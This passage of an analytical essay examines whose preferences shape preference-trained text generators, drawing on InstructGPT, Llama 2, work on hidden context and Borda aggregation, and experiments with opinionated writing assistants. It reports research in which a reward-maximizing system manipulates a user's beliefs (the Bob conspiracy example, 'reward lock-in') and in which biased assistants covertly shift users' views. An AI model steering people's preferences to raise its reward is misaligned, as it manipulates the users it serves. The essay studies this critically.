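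James Griffin defends a related view in *Well-Being* (1986), that a person's life goes well when she gets the things she would want if she properly appreciated what they are like. Neither philosopher treats the person's current choice as final or lets someone else's values replace hers. Hindsight adds one missing piece of information, how things turned out. Critiques and debate are meant to remove errors of reasoning.

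The main objection is that a fully informed version of a person might be too different from the actual person to speak for them. Connie Rosati and David Sobel developed versions of this objection in the 1990s. Knowing what every possible life is like from the inside would change someone's character and tastes. Some experiences also depend on ignorance of other experiences. Sobel's example is someone raised in an Amish community, whose way of life is partly defined by not knowing the alternatives. No one could hold all this knowledge vividly from a single point of view and compare the lives fairly, so there may be no fact about what the informed version would want.

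Railton's account partly answers this objection. The informed Lonnie says what he would want for the Lonnie who is ill and lacks his knowledge, rather than what he would want for himself. This deals with differences in taste, though Rosati still asks why anyone should defer to a person so unlike herself. A more modest reply, closer to Griffin's version, is to correct only the mistakes that bear on the choice at hand. The designer needs to know whose changes caused the delay, what her contract allows and whether the client tends to exploit concessions, rather than every life she could have led. Learning these things would leave her the same person, and there is usually a fact about which draft she would then choose.

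Limited correction can still mislead, since a true but partial fact may lead someone to a worse choice. Learning that the client is short of money might make her generous if she does not also learn that he has treated other freelancers the same way. The modest reply also works less well when the choice changes the person who later judges it. A year with an AI companion may change what somebody wants from friends, so her judgments before and after that year can disagree even if both are well informed.

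## Whose direction does a preference-trained generator carry?

Better-informed judgments still come from somebody. If the designer's assistant leans towards apology, that is partly because particular people compared replies under instructions that somebody else wrote. Companies rarely publish these details now, but OpenAI did for InstructGPT in 2022, so that model is a good example for tracing who made the choices.

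### Who did the choosing

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the online labour suppliers Upwork and Scale AI. OpenAI gave candidates a screening test and favoured those who agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which replies were better, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement. People whose taste differed sharply from the researchers' were therefore less likely to supply any data. Of the 19 contractors who answered an anonymous survey, three quarters were under 35, about a fifth were Filipino, another fifth were Bangladeshi, and 17% were American.

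Customers wrote 80% of the 33,207 requests used to train the reward model, and the contractors wrote the rest. For most of the project, OpenAI took its customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. The contractors could not see how a customer planned to use a reply.

The researchers wrote the rules for judging and answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. While collecting training data, they told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations they reversed the order. A contractor following instructions could therefore prefer one reply during data collection and the other during evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with the preferences of the contractors, the researchers and, through the requests they submitted, the customers, and they don't claim to have captured human values in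 general.

The contractors ranked between four and nine replies per request, so they read between 133,000 and 299,000 replies. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored another 256,000 that no rater ranked, so by then people and the reward model had judged roughly the same number. After release, the generator can write millions of replies that no rater sees.

Meta collected far more choices for its chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons. Annotators wrote a request, chose between two replies and rated how strongly they preferred the one they chose on a four-level scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better".

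Meta then decided how those choices would count. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The reward came from the safety score if Meta had tagged the request as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and from the helpfulness score otherwise. In Meta's tests, that threshold caught 55% of unsafe replies. Meta also left out of reward model training every comparison in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safe one.

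*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' practices, reports that Anthropic first trained its 2022 reward models on votes from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. So some of the people whose choices trained these models were judging what other people had written for readers of those sites, not a chatbot's responses.

### Newer data and AI judges

Newer public figures for dataset size are no larger. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, gives 100,000 to 500,000 pairs as the usual size of a reward model's training set. It lists human comparisons at $2 to $5 each and AI judgments at a tenth of that, with AI judges agreeing with people 85–90% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so the handbook's agreement rate may come from easier pairs.

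In open research, it is often hard to tell how many pairs a person chose. *RightDiff* (2026) draws about 109,000 pairs from four public collections. One pairs correct programs with versions that contain deliberate bugs, so nobody had to state a preference. Another public collection, UltraFeedback, uses ratings by GPT-4. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that an independent reward model often disagreed with those ratings, although this does not show which was wrong.

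An AI judge has learned from human writing and usually from human choices. Human selection still enters the data, but less directly, and whoever writes the judge's instructions has more influence than any single rater.

Customer reactions are the only human signal that grows as a product is used more. A product as busy as Cursor's autocomplete collects more human choices in a day than InstructGPT's contractors made in the whole project, though each choice records only a quick reaction.

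### How much the choices can tell a model

A choice between two replies has two possible outcomes, so it supplies at most one bit. A ranking of k replies has k! possible outcomes and supplies at most log₂(k!) bits, which is 4.6 bits for four replies and 18.5 for nine. Ignoring ties, InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings supplied at most 152,000 bits (19 kilobytes) if each covered four replies, and at most 613,000 bits (77 kilobytes) if each covered nine. A Llama 2 comparison also records the strength of the preference, so it has eight possible outcomes and supplies at most three bits. All 1.4 million comparisons supplied at most 4.3 million bits, or about half a megabyte.

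Disagreement lowers these ceilings. Suppose that each pair contains one reply that raters would settle on after discussion, and that each rater independently picks it with probability a. Two raters then agree with this probability:

a² + (1−a)²

An agreement rate of 73% implies that a choice matches the reply the raters would settle on about 84% of the time (a ≈ 0.84). Each choice therefore gives only 0.36 bits of information about which reply that is.

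The contractors gave more information when they wrote answers than when they ranked them. Before preference training, OpenAI trained the model on about 13,000 sample answers, and those written for the contractors' own requests averaged 38 tokens. If each token carried two bits, an answer of that length would hold 76 bits, four times as much as the longest ranking. The argument about past selection leaves these answers out because it starts from a model already trained on them.

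The selection built into a generator's output can far exceed these totals. A generator equivalent to best-of-16 shifts each reply by 2.65 bits from the base model. Across a billion replies, that comes to 2.65 billion bits, more than 600 times the most that Llama 2's annotators could have supplied.

A machine can apply a person's rule many times without further human input, so it would be wrong to conclude that people did only a six-hundredth of the selecting. Suppose that half of the base model's replies run past 150 words, and a manager decides that none should. Enforcing the limit adds one bit of selection per reply, or a billion bits over a billion replies, though the manager made only one decision.

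But the small total limits how much detail the raters can have specified. The largest InstructGPT model has 175 billion adjustable numbers, and a few hundred thousand bits are too few to set them. Training on human writing had already taught the model what a polite email looks like, and the raters' choices made some kinds of polite email more likely than others.

Generalization lets those choices affect replies that no rater saw, but it adds no new choices, and nobody has confirmed that they extend to those replies. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well the learned pattern carries over to new people by dividing the contractors into five groups, training reward models on four groups at a time and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. The contractors agreed with one another only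 73% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

The reward models had evidently learned a taste that the contractors shared. But the contractors had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, so the result doesn't show that the designer shares that taste.

How much of the direction is human depends on whether one measures information or influence. The raters supplied little information but had a great deal of influence, since a generator trained by raters who consistently preferred blunt replies would write bluntly to everyone. Where their choices left a question open, the model's earlier training and the way networks generalize determined the answer, which may or may not match what the raters were trying to achieve.

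### One score for people who disagree

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were each judged by only one contractor, for cost reasons, so the data hide any disagreement between contractors. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the MultiPref dataset, which has four judgments per comparison from a total of 227 annotators. To imitate ordinary practice, it keeps one of the four at random.

Collecting several judgments doesn't necessarily preserve the disagreement among raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends three annotators per pair and discards pairs with less than 70% agreement, which removes every two-to-one split. If 60% of raters prefer a firm reply to the designer's client and 40% prefer a soft one, all three raters agree in 28% of cases (0.6³ + 0.4³), and they choose the firm reply in 77% of those. The filter therefore raises the majority from 60% to 77% and triples the gap between the two learned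 rewards.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses what reward models do with such data. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but that the reward model doesn't see, such as the rater's identity. It proves that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks replies by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is the probability that raters prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

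This rule can overrule a majority. Suppose raters compare three replies to the client, and 60% of them rank a firm refusal first, a partial discount second and a full refund last. The other 40% rank the discount first, the refund second and the refusal last.

| Reply | Preferred to the refusal | Preferred to the discount | Preferred to the refund | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm refusal | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
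| Partial discount | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Full refund | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the discount first, although 60% of raters prefer the refusal over the discount. If the raters had never seen the refund, the refusal would have come first. Whoever decides which drafts the raters compare can therefore change the result without changing any rater's preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer the refund to the discount, the discount's average would fall to 40% and the refusal would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who care about a chatbot's politics might.

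The method also ignores how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that learns from its users' ratings. Most users come from well-off families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. The mention is worth 1.2 units on average, but the reward model learns to avoid mentioning it.

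Their alternative estimates a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number, so disagreement produces a wide range. On data that mixed judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, the method detected the conflict. Penalizing replies with a wide range also made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. The method can show that people disagree, but someone still has to decide whose preference counts.

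### What a personal model changes

Developers can respond to disagreement by training different reward models for different people. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) describes training a general reward model and then adapting it to each of four domains. Ouyang and colleagues suggest models that groups with different values could adjust for themselves. A company could go further and train on one user's choices.

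If the designer picks one of four drafts three times a day for 250 working days, she supplies at most 1,500 bits a year, about a hundredth of the lowest estimate for InstructGPT's contractors. A personal model would therefore still have to take most of its behaviour from other people's choices. Her picks could only select among tendencies the model already had, though that may be enough for many purposes. For example, three bits can assign her to one of eight typical styles of business letter.

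A personal model also learns from past versions of its user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns a reward model from his current preferences and then trains against it. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy patterns of thinking at the start, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. The paper calls this "reward lock-in".

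### When the drafts change the person choosing

Most training methods assume that people's preferences stay the same. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, the person has a state, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods, and the system's actions can change that state. Each state has its own reward function, so the developer has to decide which state's reward function to use to score each action.

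Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his original standard, but it also turns him into a believer, so each later one scores +100. The total is +100 after three steps and grows with each further step. A system that maximizes Bob's reactions as they occur and looks more than two steps ahead will therefore always convert him.

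Scoring by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts as a believer, the system will act to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the standard and find that each either rewards some influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many situations. They also note that the mathematics alone can't be used to tell good influence from bad, because the same numbers could describe a story in which the influence seems welcome.

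Experiments with writing assistants suggest that such influence occurs in practice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Most participants did not notice the bias, according to AIhub's *writing with ai help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that writing with an assistant feels like expressing one's own thoughts with some help.

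A follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Neither warning participants beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards reduced the shift (Neuroscience News, *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*). The researchers deliberately built in the bias and measured opinions soon after the task, so these studies don't show how much an ordinary assistant changes people's views over a year.

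If a company trains its next model on what users accept, such shifts can build up. In the earlier example of warm and brisk replies, a 55% preference for warmth led training to make 88% of the replies warm. If people's preferences then move a fifth of the way towards what they read, 62% will prefer warm replies. A new model trained on their choices will write warm replies 99% of the time, and after another shift of the same kind, 69% of people will prefer them. The one-fifth is an invented figure, but any positive fraction would move preferences in the same direction. Each new set of preference data would seem to confirm that the company had been right to train for warmth.

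### Skill, custom and delegation

Defenders of the amortization argument can reply that people rarely direct their work by making fresh choices. The designer can write a firm email without weighing every phrase, because years of answers from clients have taught her which phrases work. We would still call the email hers, even though she did the weighing earlier. Skill is past selection that has become automatic, so selecting in advance doesn't in itself take away a person's direction.

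Other people can also do part of the selecting. In parts of South America, people prepare cassava by a long procedure that removes a natural poison, and many of them could not explain why each step matters. Someone who shortens the procedure may see no harm until years later, so following the custom serves people better than working out a method for themselves. The designer may also delegate her tax return to an accountant, and it is still her return when she signs it.

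Each of these comparisons also shows something the generator lacks. The designer developed her habits with her own clients, and she finds out when a phrase backfires. The cassava procedure survived because people who followed it stayed healthy, whereas raters judged replies within minutes and usually didn't learn what would have come of them. An accountant can ask about an odd receipt and may lose a client over a mistake.

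InstructGPT's contractors could not do any of this for a later user. They knew nothing about the designer's client, and a contractor who changed her mind about apologies could not change the model's weights. The company that developed the model can revise the stored choices by retraining it, but it hears from the designer only through the signals it decides to collect.

### Four criteria applied to the email

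The disagreement becomes easier to settle if "human direction" is broken down into four criteria:

- Same person: the designer made the earlier choices, or authorised whoever did.
- Same purpose: the earlier choosers were selecting for what she now wants.
- Power to revise: she can change the stored choices when they turn out to be wrong.
- Endorsement once informed: she would still accept their influence if she knew how they affect her drafts.

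The table applies them to five kinds of past choice that could shape her reply to the client.

| Source of the past choices | Same person | Same purpose | Power to revise | Endorsement once informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own habits | Yes | Yes, if this client resembles earlier ones | Yes, with effort | Likely, if they have served her well |
| A colleague she briefs | Authorised by her | Yes, if she briefs him well | Yes, by telling him | Likely |
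| A freelancers' association's standard letter | No | In part | Yes, by editing or dropping it | She can read it and decide |
| A generator trained on raters' choices | No | For clarity and manners, but not for concessions | Over the draft, but not over the tendency | Depends on the feature |
| A generator trained on her own picks | Yes | Yes, if this client resembles earlier ones | Only through later picks and retraining | Uncertain, because its drafts influenced her picks |

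Strangers also wrote the standard letter, yet it does better than the rater-trained generator. The designer can read the whole letter and see that it offers a discount in the second paragraph, but she cannot inspect the generator's tendencies this way. If four drafts all offer a discount, that might reflect what raters liked or what her request implied.

For the rater-trained generator, the answer also varies between features of the draft. Its drafts are clear and polite because people preferred clear and polite replies, and she wants those qualities too. OpenAI's evaluation rules also told contractors that a polite reply to an email should not invent facts, such as that the sender is free next weekend. If raters followed the same rule during training, they did a job she would gladly have delegated. The decision to offer this client money back is different, because no rater knew about the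 late changes he had asked for or had a stake in the fee.

So past choosers can act for her on questions where almost anyone writing such an email would want the same thing. On questions that depend on her situation, the draft reflects the preferences of the raters and the company, which become hers only if she notices them and agrees. The fourth step of the amortization argument is too broad because much of the human direction in the search belongs to people who were not working for her.

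### Do people endorse the influence once they know about it?

The evidence on informed endorsement favours generators more than critics might expect. In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. An AI model then produced its own version from what each writer had supplied, and the researchers asked the writer to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed the AI version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. Convenience can't explain that preference, because they had already written their own.

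Separate readers then rated both versions without knowing which paragraphs came from AI. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. The writers also seemed friendlier and less angry, which would matter to a designer who wanted to sound firm. Writers welcomed AI making their text clearer, but most did not want it to make their views seem more extreme.

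Röttger and colleagues then warned a new group about such effects. The warnings changed neither how often people edited the AI version nor how often they preferred it. Writers may have knowingly accepted some distortion in return for clearer text. But the warnings covered only what AI tends to do in general. Writers were not told that readers would find this particular AI version more extreme than their own paragraph, so they may have assumed it was an exception.

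The researchers also trained reward models to select drafts that distorted the writer's stance less. This worked, but writers accepted the selected drafts less often. A company that trains its generator on acceptance would therefore tend to push it towards drafts that distort more, which people prefer despite effects they say they don't want.

A specific disclosure might work better than a general warning. The assistant could show the designer that it offers a concession in 45% of its replies to complaints, compared with 10% before preference training, and let her change that share. She still wouldn't know the raters, but she would know what they had contributed and could revise it, as she can with the standard letter. Röttger and colleagues did not test such a control. To offer one, the company would first have to measure the tendency and notice that a user might want to decide about concessions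 herself.
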